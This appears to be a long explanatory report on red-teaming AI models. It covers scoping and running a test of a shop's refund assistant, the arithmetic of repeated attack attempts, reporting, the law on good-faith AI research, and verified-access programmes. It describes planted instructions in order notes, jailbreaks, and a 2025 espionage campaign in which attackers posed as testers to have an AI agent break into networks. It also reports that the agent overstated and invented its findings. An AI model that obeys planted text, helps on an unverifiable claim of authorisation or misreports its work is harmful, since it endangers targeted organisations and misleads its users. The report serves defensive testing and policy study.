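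The shop must also choose between testing the live assistant and testing a copy. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that tests on a live system can slow the service for real customers and set off alarms. If the application learns from its conversations, hostile messages may also leave it damaged after the test. The institute wants the parties to discuss beforehand how far they could restore the system to its earlier state. A copy avoids most of these problems, but its results may not hold for the live system.

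The differences that matter between the test copy and the live assistant are often small. The copy may use last month's model, or give the order tool wider permissions for a developer's convenience. Before the test begins, the shop can record the model version, instructions, filters and permissions for both. After finding a problem in the copy, the tester could make one or two harmless checks on the live assistant, such as asking about a dummy order, if the scope allows it.

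The Japanese institute suggests that testers may ask for a temporary change to monitoring, because an exercise can produce many alerts. But OWASP wants red teams to find out whether monitoring works, which they can't do if someone has switched it off. The shop could leave the alarms on and tell only a few people about the test, one of whom must be able to stop a fraud analyst from calling the police.

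### Stopping, logging and deleting

Before anything has gone wrong, testers and owners find it easier to agree on when to stop. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants them to agree on the likely damage, the criteria for stopping or continuing, and the steps for recovery. They can use the owner's existing procedure for security incidents if there is one. Good stop conditions are events that anybody can recognise. "Stop if a real customer's name appears on the screen" is better than "Stop if the test becomes risky", because the tester would have to decide what counts as risky.

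The people on the contact list have to be reachable during the hours of the test. A real attack might happen in the same week, and the institute warns that staff may respond wrongly or too late, perhaps because they mistake it for the exercise. The tester should be able to confirm within minutes whether a login or burst of messages was hers. She also needs someone to call when she finds a serious flaw, since the institute expects her to pass on urgent findings without waiting for the report.

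Records serve as evidence and as instructions for repeating an attack after a fix. The institute recommends taking screenshots when an attack works and sending manual tests through a proxy, a relay that captures everything passing between the tester and the application. OWASP advises owners to log prompts at every stage of processing. Software may rewrite the customer's message or add a retrieved document before the model receives it, and without a record of these changes, the shop might not be able to reproduce the failure.

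The logs are dangerous because they contain working attacks and may contain personal data leaked during the test. The Japanese institute recommends storing them securely for a specified period. It also recommends that, when a test ends, the testers ask the owner to suspend or delete temporary accounts and restore any defences that were relaxed. The shop should also remove text the tester planted in order notes, because it could keep influencing the assistant. If an outside firm does the work, the institute suggests a contract that covers confidentiality, security measures and audits, forbids subcontracting, and settles who pays if the exercise causes damage.

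### Why one attempt proves little

An assistant can give different answers to the same message, so one refusal is weak evidence of how safe it is. One successful attack proves that the failure can happen, but not how often.

Suppose a certain message gets an ineligible refund with probability p each time someone sends it in a new conversation. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all miss the failure is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 10, this is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so about nine in ten testers who stop after ten attempts will see no failure and may wrongly report that there is none.

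To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, she needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which comes to 299 attempts at p = 1%. The same formula gives the attacker's prospects:

| Chance of failure per attempt | Chance that ten attempts all miss it | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts |
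| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% | 29 | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | 99% |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 | 10% |

NeuralTrust lists both attack success rate and "pass@k" among the manual's metrics. Pass@k usually means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an assistant resists a message 99% of the time, the attack success rate is 1%. Someone who can send that message 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the money, so the pass@100 is 63%. Both figures describe the same weakness, but pass@100 is more useful to a shop that lets customers try repeatedly.

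OWASP gives the example of a prompt that finally works after 15 attempts, and sensibly says the team should flag it as a potential vulnerability. Fifteen attempts would be a poor limit, though, because a team that always stopped there would have an 86% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts.

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Messages in one conversation aren't independent, because the model processes the earlier ones along with the latest, so the tester should count a whole conversation as one attempt and start a new one for the next. The chance of success can also change if the provider updates the model during the test. Some settings make a model's output nearly constant, in which case sending the same message 299 times reveals little more than sending it once.

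Attackers try to raise their chance of success by reading each refusal and changing the next message. If that chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per attempt, an attacker has about a 43% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, compared with 10% for someone who keeps sending the original message. The table therefore probably understates the shop's risk if its attackers learn. Also, 299 failures with one message don't show whether an untried message would fail. The Japan AI Safety Institute accordingly recommends combining automated tools, which run known attacks in bulk, with people who adapt to the replies as a real attacker would.

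Owners can lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting attempts. If the shop locks an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once per account. With twenty accounts, the attacker gets 100 attempts and a 63% chance. This is one reason OWASP wants monitoring to detect unusual patterns across many attacks, even if each is too minor to trigger an alarm.

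Automatic scoring of large runs makes mistakes. If a scoring program wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as failures, 300 attempts on a perfectly secure assistant will produce about three false alarms, as many as a real failure rate of 1% would produce. Both OWASP and the Japanese institute want people to check the tools' results. The problem is easier to avoid for refunds, because the tester can count entries in the payment tool's log instead of interpreting the assistant's replies.

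### Report and retest

OWASP wants each finding to include the test case, the evidence, an assessment of the impact and a specific recommendation. It uses four levels of severity, from "critical", which needs immediate attention, to "low", for minor issues the owner can track. Severity is separate from frequency. A leak of the whole customer database could be critical even if it succeeds in only one attempt in a thousand, while a rude reply in every tenth conversation might not be.

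The Japanese procedure produces two reports. The testers write the first, which explains what they tried, what worked, how the successful attacks could affect the system and whether the operator noticed them. The managers responsible for the application then write a final report that adds the business impact and possible remedies. This division keeps testers from guessing at the shop's finances, but it also gives managers a chance to soften bad news. The shop could reduce that risk by sending both reports to senior management. The institute wants the reports strictly protected because an attacker could use them.

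A retest has to be large enough to detect the change being claimed. Suppose a shop's AI assistant granted 11 of 50 ineligible requests (22%) before a fix and none of 50 afterwards. The assistant has clearly improved, but a true failure rate of almost 6% would still produce no failures in 50 attempts about one time in twenty, so this result doesn't show that the problem is gone.

The amount of retesting depends on the kind of fix. If the shop only rewrote its system instructions, the tester needs to make many attempts, because the model's output will still vary. If the shop made the payment tool reject any order more than thirty days old, the tester can check that code with a few well-chosen dates and then concentrate on whether the assistant can supply a false date. In the remediation phase NeuralTrust describes, the team turns successful attacks into tests that run automatically whenever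 developers change the application. These tests guard against an old failure returning after a model update, but an attacker who uses new wording may still get through.

### A scope for the refund assistant

The following scope is invented, but it shows how these decisions could fit on a page.

| Item | Agreed terms |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Find out whether a customer can obtain a forbidden refund or see another customer's orders, and whether the assistant treats customers differently because of their names. |
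| What counts as failure | The dummy payment tool accepts a refund on an order over 30 days old. Order details appear in the wrong account. Decisions on identical requests differ by name more than chance would explain. |
| Dates | 2–13 November 2026, weekdays, 09:00–17:00. |
| Included | A copy of the assistant with its current instructions, filters and order lookup. The rented model, through a separate access key and within the provider's terms. |
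| Excluded | The live website and order database, all servers run by suppliers, and attempts to deceive staff. |
| Assumed attackers | A customer with an account, and an outsider who can write order notes. The tester receives the system instructions. |
| Allowed | Any wording in any language, false claims about test orders, planted text in test order notes, and automated messages at up to 20 a minute. |
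| Forbidden | Seeking content that the model provider bans, flooding a service, entering real personal data, or using any login found during the test. |
| Accounts and data | Twenty invented customers, each with orders aged 10, 30, 31 and 60 days. The copy holds no real customer data. |
| Payments | The shop removes the live payment credentials and blocks the connection to the payment company. A dummy tool replaces the live one. Both sides watch a £1 trial refund before testing starts. |
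| Attempts | 300 new conversations for each main scenario, then three days of free exploration. |
| Stop at once if | Real customer data appears, a request reaches the payment company, the live service slows down, or nobody can explain an action in the logs. |
| Contacts | The test lead, the shop's on-call engineer and its fraud manager, with phone numbers. Any of them can stop the test. |
| Logs | The tester keeps all messages, retrieved documents, tool requests and version numbers in encrypted storage, and deletes them 90 days after the retest. |
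| Report and retest | Urgent findings by phone the same day, full report by 20 November, retest from 7 December. The shop deletes test accounts and planted notes after the retest. |
| Signatures | Someone entitled to authorise the test for the shop, and the tester. The provider's written clarification of its terms is attached. |

The payment line needs the most care. Telling the assistant not to make real payments would be worthless, because the test is meant to get it to ignore instructions. Removing the credentials stops the copy from paying anyone, whatever the model produces, and blocking the connection protects the shop if someone has left a second set in a forgotten file.

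The dummy must also accept the same requests as the live tool, make the same checks and return the same error messages, and it should record what it would have paid. If the live tool rejects old orders and the dummy accepts everything, the tester will report losses that couldn't occur. If the dummy has a date check that the live tool lacks, she will miss the most important flaw. The trial refund lets both sides confirm that the dummy records a payment and that no money leaves the bank, but someone still has to compare the dummy's checks with the live tool's.

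The shop's scope excludes attempts to deceive staff, so the test leaves out most of the runtime layer and won't show whether employees approve refunds too readily on the assistant's advice. That may be a fair choice for a first test, but the test report should state the exclusion so that nobody assumes this was covered.

### Evidence from practice

It is hard to know how many teams work this carefully, because companies disclose little about their tests. Feffer and colleagues drew the six cases in their 2024 paper from public reports and news stories about models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The paper is now partly out of date, and they didn't claim that the cases represented the whole industry.

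Their cases show how choices about people, time and scoring narrowed each test, whatever its stated goal. Crowdsourced teams had little time and kept to easy targets, so they may have left harder attacks untested. Subject experts had more freedom and explored different risks in more detail. Where developers used language models to attack other models, they scored the results with classifiers trained on existing datasets, which covered only certain kinds of offensive reply.

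Feffer and colleagues also found no standard for reporting. Only three of the six exercises led to the publication of specific harmful examples, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Secrecy can be justified, especially in national-security tests. But the researchers warn that, with so little standard practice, treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

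One proposed bank of questions covers the stages before, during and after a test. Which version is under test, and with what safeguards? What specific vulnerability is the team looking for, and how much risk is acceptable? Do the testers have resources similar to those of a real adversary? Who will see the report, and who has to fix the problems? The shop's one-page scope answers most of these, but it doesn't say how much risk the shop would accept. Without that limit, if testers obtained one wrongful refund in 300 attempts, people could disagree about whether the assistant passed.

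OWASP's profiles of five unnamed AI organisations are more favourable. One organisation has had a formal AI red-teaming process since 2018 and tests both base models and finished applications. It uses automation to send thousands of prompts and people to look for gaps. The profiles describe methods but not how many serious failures those methods found or missed, so they are weak evidence about results.

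OWASP's criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor are meant to help buyers tell meaningful adversarial testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offers. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the warning signs include stock jailbreaks sold as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that look only at a model's output when the application can also take actions. Good signs include custom tests that produce new findings, reproducible results, and human checks of serious findings.

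Buyers can use the criteria to turn several of the complaints about vagueness into questions for vendors. The shop could ask a vendor how it calculates severity, whether it tests requests to the payment tool, and how it keeps destructive actions inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can do no harm. Help Net Security adds that buyers should get specific answers about how long a vendor keeps their data and whether outside model providers receive it. A vendor that sends every conversation to another company's model for scoring adds a supplier the shop may not have considered.

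Even so, the criteria don't define the purpose of a test. A vendor might meet all of them and spend two weeks testing for abusive language without checking the payment tool, because the shop never mentioned that it was worried about refunds. The criteria also do little about the lack of public reporting that Feffer and colleagues described, since a buyer can keep even an excellent report private.

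## The case that good faith can stand in for permission

Supporters of the good-faith view think that letting owners refuse tests gives them too much control over flaws that may harm other people. They would say that the student who returned the refund and reported the fault helped the shop, and that the law should treat her as a tester even though nobody hired her.

A company that agrees to a test can still pick testers who won't embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues raise this conflict of interest about AI developers that invite selected outsiders to examine their models. They add that a developer's own safety staff may be too few and too similar to represent users around the world.

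Outsiders have found flaws after release that developers' own checks had not prevented. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses that appear in languages with little training text, and ways to remove a model's safeguards without detection by training it further through the developer's own service. A ban on this work mostly deters law-abiding people, while criminals keep looking for the same flaws. The developer then hears about fewer flaws and is no safer.

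The public also has few other ways to check how chatbots behave. Anyone can read the posts on most social media sites, but only the person who asked sees a chatbot's reply. Most leading models also require an account, so a developer can end research by closing the researcher's account.

### What seven developers allowed in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies for seven systems to find out how much outside testing their developers tolerated. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Inflection-1, Meta's Llama 2, Midjourney v6 and Cohere's Command. They checked whether each developer gave researchers special access, paid for reports of security flaws, or offered a safe harbour, which is a promise to protect testers who meet stated conditions. They also looked at how each developer enforced its rules and whether suspended users could appeal.

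OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all paid for reports of security flaws, and some developers offered safe harbours. But both mostly covered traditional security problems, such as a way into another user's account. The same developers' usage rules forbade jailbreaks and attempts to produce hate speech or misinformation, so researchers who studied those had no such protection. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

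Enforcement was hard to predict. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement actions, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at four of the seven companies, most often at Midjourney. One of the suspended accounts belonged to Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was testing whether Midjourney's image generator copied other people's work.

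The paper's comparison of policies is stronger evidence than its account of how researchers reacted to them, which comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They say that some researchers chose milder subjects, or shared findings only with close contacts, for fear of losing access. They acknowledge that the sample is skewed because it leaves out anyone the rules had already put off. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, which suggests that many researchers worked under a threat the company seldom carried out.

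This describes policies as of early 2024. OpenAI had already widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper, though the exact scope remained ambiguous. Any of the seven may have changed its terms since, so a tester needs to read the ones in force on the day she starts.

### Lawsuits and locked accounts

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises, one of which is a legal safe harbour. Under it, a developer agrees not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules. The developer also treats the research as authorised under the CFAA, waives any of its own terms that would forbid the work, and publicly states that the work was authorised if somebody else sues the researcher.

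A developer could keep its promise not to sue and still close the researcher's account. A technical safe harbour is meant to prevent this. The developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offers an appeal when it suspends one, and restores the account if the researcher followed the rules. It also agrees not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. For someone halfway through a study, this protection may matter more than the promise not to sue. It matters less for a model such as Llama 2, which researchers can download and test on their own machines.

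The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher's prompts look much like an abuser's to software that screens for abuse. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the developer can trace. The organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has been a similar intermediary for researchers using Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues propose that developers who won't share decisions about access run an open appeals process instead, preferably with independent reviewers.

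Neither promise protects a researcher from criminal charges. In some places, generating certain images is a crime whatever the reason, and a developer can't waive the criminal law. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to say what responsible testers may do and, where necessary, to protect them by statute.

### The US Justice Department's charging policy

The US Department of Justice moved toward this view in 2022, when it announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. Its definition of such research does not require the owner's consent, so the policy could protect the student even if the shop objected.

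But the policy only guides federal prosecutors. It doesn't stop a company from suing under the same Act if it can show enough loss, and state prosecutors can use their own states' computer-crime laws. The department could also change the policy without Congress, because it isn't a statute.

The department's definition is also limited to testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". The student can reasonably say that an assistant which pays out money against the shop's rules has one. Someone who sends the assistant the same complaint under forty different names, to see whether it treats foreign customers worse, has a weaker claim to be looking for a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition to cover this kind of testing, but prosecutors don't have to accept that extension.

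### How the copyright exemption failed

American researchers also had to worry about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had copying in mind, but the law also covers software because programs are copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Good-faith security researchers already had one in 2023, when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let researchers get past access controls on generative AI models to study bias.

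The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records that supporters, including a group of academics, then asked the Office to extend the exemption to research on other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents thought the request far too broad. The bodies behind copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into disc players, so an exemption for "AI systems" might let people break the protection on films.

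Shira Perlmutter, the Register, narrowed the request to generative AI systems that companies offer as online services, since almost all the evidence concerned those. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. She still recommended refusing the request because, given what the researchers actually did, she didn't think section 1201 was the obstacle to their work.

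| What researchers did | Why the Register thought it probably wasn't circumvention |
| --- | --- |
| Opened a new account after a ban, or used a colleague's | A password check does control access, but most district courts have held that someone who enters valid credentials doesn't circumvent it, even without authorisation. |
| Worked around a limit on the number of requests | Such a limit asks users to wait and doesn't ask them for a key. Software that adds pauses is complying with it. |
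| Wrote jailbreak prompts | Safeguards let through an almost endless variety of prompts, and nothing showed that the system processes a jailbreak differently from any other message. |

Perlmutter allowed that a researcher who hacked the login system itself might well violate section 1201. She thought that adding strings of seemingly random characters to a prompt came closest to traditional circumvention, but perhaps still didn't qualify.

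The supporters' own evidence also counted against them. One team cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions, but it didn't say that copyright law had deterred it. After Midjourney banned him, Southen opened two more accounts and finished his study. The Office also quoted Longpre and colleagues' remark that legal safe harbours don't prevent suspensions. They had written it to argue for a technical safe harbour as well, but the Office used it as evidence that a legal exemption wouldn't help.

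The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register has to consult, agreed with her about accounts and request limits but disagreed about jailbreaks. NTIA considered it circumvention to use a jailbreak to extract system instructions that a model's developer had trained it not to reveal. It also gave more weight than she did to researchers' statements that they feared liability, and it supported an exemption. Failing that, it wanted her to read the existing security exemption as covering some research on biased output. She declined, partly because that exemption applies to devices people have lawfully acquired or have authorisation to test, and these researchers met neither condition.

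Permission still mattered to Perlmutter, who said she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption for tests on other companies' servers that the researchers had no legal right to use. She thought the cost of the computing might affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services.

Levy reported in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that the Library of Congress accepted the recommendation. The rejection still helps researchers in one respect, because a developer that sued over an ordinary jailbreak would have to explain why the Copyright Office was wrong about section 1201, although a court could still prefer NTIA's reading. Perlmutter worried that an exemption might imply that researchers without one were breaking the law. But the decision did not address contracts or suspended accounts, which she had identified as the real obstacle.

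The Register of Copyrights suggested that Congress might wish to act and invited supporters to try again. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the petition period for the next round closed on 24 August 2026. On 28 October the Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, with the first comments due on 7 December. Anyone who argues for an AI research exemption in this round will need to identify a specific project that someone abandoned because of section 1201, which supporters did not do in 2024. Security researchers can expect to keep their exemption, since the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices.

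### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

If contracts and accounts are the main obstacle, companies can remove it themselves. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that let organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. The protection covers research on unintended outputs and ways around safety rules, which older security promises tended to leave out.

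Under HackerOne's guidelines, an organisation also shouldn't have "sole discretion" to decide that a researcher acted in bad faith. The two sides should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to accepted practice in security research. The organisation can't withdraw the protection because of a later disagreement. Nor should protection depend on whether the researcher accepted certain terms when she submitted her report, since that would leave her earlier work uncovered.

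It is unclear how many organisations have adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research. The older safe harbour, for traditional security research, is on by default in new programmes, but organisations have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne named Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and others as customers in the launch announcement, but did not say that any of them had adopted it. A researcher can check whether a programme has adopted it by looking for a badge on the programme's page.

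The student also has to check what the programme includes, because adopting the safe harbour doesn't widen the programme's scope. The safe harbour covers only AI systems the organisation owns or controls. If the refund shop adopted it, the student could test the shop's system instructions and tools, but the shop couldn't promise that the company supplying its model would tolerate jailbreaks.

A promise of this sort is the owner's permission, given in advance to anyone who behaves well. It works for owners who want outside help but can't sign a contract with every student who might offer it. It doesn't address owners who want no tests at all, and they were the reason for looking beyond permission.

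### The promised reform in the UK

A statutory defence could protect a tester even when the owner objects. The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no such defence, and security workers have complained about this for years. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* describes how police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after somebody wrongly connected his research with WannaCry, the malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. In 2020 the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, reported that 80% of security professionals worried about prosecution for doing their jobs. A campaign's own survey is a poor measure of how often prosecutions happen, but it suggests that the law makes people nervous.

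In January 2025 Patrick Vallance, the science minister, rejected proposed amendments, arguing that they could give cyber criminals a loophole. By February 2026 opposition MPs were trying to force a review. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records a committee debate in which Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed that the government examine the need for a statutory defence within a year of a network security bill becoming law.

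The King's Speech of May 2026 then included reform of the Act in a planned National Security Bill. The government said it would "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", but didn't set out a legal defence. CyberUp, which had proposed a four-pillar framework for protecting professionals the month before, said it would judge the bill by whether it contained a clear, workable defence for good-faith work, including research into vulnerabilities.

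Researchers should not assume that they have this defence yet. The National Security (State Threats) Bill passed quickly through the Commons, but it deals with threats from foreign states, and its progress does not show that the hacking reform advanced too. Westminster Brief's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026) reports that Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, opened the second reading on 17 June 2026, and TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026) shows that MPs approved the third reading the same day without a vote.

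The wording will matter to people who test AI in good faith. A defence for "cyber security professionals" might not cover a student, and a defence for finding vulnerabilities might not cover a journalist checking whether an assistant gives worse advice to women.

### False claims and careless tests

Any good-faith rule has to answer Vallance's objection that a thief can claim he was testing. The thief can even prepare this excuse by writing a polite report to the shop before he starts, then sending it only if someone notices him.

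Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour should depend on what people did, which others can examine afterwards, and not on what they say they intended. A researcher has to stay within the systems the rules include, avoid disrupting them, and report flaws promptly. If someone else's data appears, she has to stop, report it at once and delete her copies. HackerOne adds that research for extortion is never in good faith. Suppose the student's messages had shown her a stranger's order. Much of what she did next would leave a trace:

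| Condition | What the shop could check | What would remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She left other people's data alone as far as possible. | How many strangers' orders the assistant showed her | Whether she was looking for them |
| She stopped when she saw a stranger's order. | The time of her last request | Whether she used another account later |
| She reported it promptly. | The date of her message, and whether she wrote before or after the shop contacted her | Whether she had told anyone else first |
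| She deleted the data. | Her written confirmation | Whether she kept a copy |
| She sought no improper gain. | Whether she returned the refund or demanded money for her silence | Whether she sold the method |

No single condition proves much, but together they leave little to gain from a false claim of good faith, because a thief who met them all would have to return what he took and tell the victim how he took it. Longpre and colleagues cite Abdo and colleagues, who argued in a 2022 proposal for social media research that this kind of protection wouldn't increase malicious use.

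That seems right about a thief who keeps the money, but it is less convincing about an intruder who hasn't decided what to do with what he finds. He can look around, sell whatever turns out to be valuable and report the rest. His reports would look exemplary, and under the conditions he would be caught only if someone connected the sale with his earlier visits. Deletion is the weakest condition, because nobody can prove that no copy exists.

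An honest person can still do a lot of damage by testing carelessly. The Justice Department's definition requires researchers to work in a way designed to avoid harm, so it would exclude someone reckless. But an outsider often doesn't know enough to design a safe test. The student has no dummy orders and can see only a text box. If she hides an instruction in a delivery note to see whether the assistant follows it, she can't tell whether the assistant will also read that note while serving somebody else.

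Restraint also conflicts with the need for good evidence, because a rare failure can take hundreds of attempts to find. On a live website, 300 requests for forbidden refunds look like an attack and take up staff time. In the refund case, the student can avoid this by reporting one success and letting the shop measure how often the failure happens.

A researcher can't demonstrate unequal treatment with minimal access, because one refusal shows nothing. She would need to send hundreds of matched requests under invented names, which requires false accounts that many services forbid. The rule of least access therefore suits theft and leaks much better than bias, even though bias is what owners have the least reason to look for themselves. A workable rule would have to allow enough requests to test for bias, and perhaps require the researcher to spread them out and pay for them.

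### Who decides what was good faith

Most people in this debate accept roughly the same conditions but disagree about who should apply them when the tester and the owner give different accounts. For example, the shop might say the student returned the refund only because its fraud team had emailed her, while she says she hadn't seen the email.

If the shop has sole discretion, she loses, or at least has to hope that the person deciding isn't the one whose mistake she exposed. The shop has the best information because it holds the logs, but it also has the strongest motive to interpret them against her. HackerOne's approach gives her a say. The outcome is less clear if the two sides also disagree about accepted practice, because the guidelines don't provide for anyone to settle it.

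Under the Justice Department's policy, a federal prosecutor decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, but the shop can still sue whatever he decides. Longpre and colleagues expect researchers to be able to justify their actions in court if necessary. A judge is independent and can make the shop produce its logs. But a case can take years, and a student who can't afford a lawyer may apologise and promise to stop even if she would have won. A statutory defence in the UK would also leave the decision to a court, and she might be investigated before her case got there.

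An independent reviewer could decide faster. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities or non-profit bodies review appeals against account suspensions, and the same reviewers could check the dates on the student's messages and the shop's email. The developer would have to agree to this, though, and the paper acknowledges that companies might choose only a few partners or exclude their critics. An owner that doesn't want outsiders testing its system has little reason to let other outsiders judge the testers' conduct, so without a law that requires it, the student's case would probably go back to the shop or to a court.

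## The case for checking who the tester is before giving access

So far the tester has mostly typed her own messages. Suppose the shop now hires her to search its payment system for flaws, and she wants an AI model to do it. The company that supplies the model has to decide whether to help before it can see how she behaves, and it isn't a party to her agreement with the shop.

The shop's tester can tell the model that she has permission, or paste in the signed scope, but a thief can make the same claim and paste in a forged one. The model can't verify the signature with the shop. If it helps anyone who claims to be authorised, it will also help the thief, but if it refuses everyone, the tester has to work without it.

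Supporters of verified access want the supplier to check, outside the conversation, who users are and what work they do. Ordinary users get a model that declines the most dangerous work, while verified users get one that helps with more of it.

### The attackers who said they were testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told the model that it was helping with defensive tests.

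The attackers aimed at about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. At one technology company, the attackers had the AI search internal databases, extract data and sort it by its value as intelligence.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

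Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned the 80 to 90% figure and complained that the company had published no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other defenders could use to check the story or look for the same intruders. The report names no victims either. By Anthropic's own account, the model often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check all its output. Anthropic also sells the model, so it may benefit from a story in which its product is powerful and its staff are vigilant.

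Whatever the correct percentage, the case for verification needs only the less disputed part of the account, in which people falsely claimed to be testers and got help. The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools for penetration testing, so an observer couldn't have told from the tools that they were attackers. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from its sustained activity, but by then the false claim had given the attackers enough time to launch it.

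An identity check might not have stopped GTG-1002. An intelligence service can register a company, hire qualified staff and wait a year, or it can steal an approved firm's login. Doing so would have taken the group time and left documents for investigators to follow. Identity checks are probably more effective against opportunists than against a patient government.

### How a tester gets access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules as of the start of December 2026. Suppose the shop's tester works for a firm with three employees.

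The firm must first prove that it exists by giving its legal name, address and registration number. An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For offensive work, Anthropic also wants evidence of competence. An established firm can show a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past twelve months.

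The firm then describes its work and applies for one of three tiers. Defense Access covers jobs such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration tests and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Approval normally covers only the firm's own systems, so the firm needs a second approval, for work on behalf of customers, to test the shop's. Usually, only the firm's staff prompt the model, and the shop receives a finished report.

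Once the firm is approved, its account gets a model with fewer restrictions. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. Both require background checks, devices controlled by the organisation and logins that resist phishing, because criminals have good reason to steal an account like this. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

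Anthropic keeps records of what members do to look for misuse, and by default people review the automated warnings. Some organisations are exempt from this record-keeping. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion". A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the rules don't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

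None of these steps establishes that the shop agreed to the test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation is the applicant's own statement. One applicant posted an approval email issued under the programme's earlier rules, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The approval lifted the default blocks on basic penetration testing for the whole account and named no target. A verified tester could therefore use the model against a shop without its owner's knowledge. She would still need the owner's permission, and verification mainly means that Anthropic would know who was responsible if she went ahead without it.

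Suppliers can also restrict which applications testers can target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes a testing product, still in early access, that runs agents in isolated environments and controls which applications they can reach. A supplier could go further and ask the target's owner to put a code on its website as proof of consent. That would build a check for the owner's permission into the tool, at least for systems with a single identifiable owner.

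### OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's two releases

Both companies divide users into similar groups, but they produce the less restricted model differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General users | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on cyber requests | Fable 5.1, which may find flaws in software but not develop exploits |
| Verified defenders | Daybreak Blue: general models with the outer filters removed | Defense Access: Mythos and other models with fewer restrictions |
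| Verified offensive testers | Daybreak Red: models trained specially for security work | Red Team Access: the same models with fewer restrictions still |
| Individuals | Can apply for both tiers | Can apply only for Defense Access |
| Most restricted | GPT-6 Cyber, at first for selected Daybreak Red customers | Specialized Access, for teams that test critical systems |

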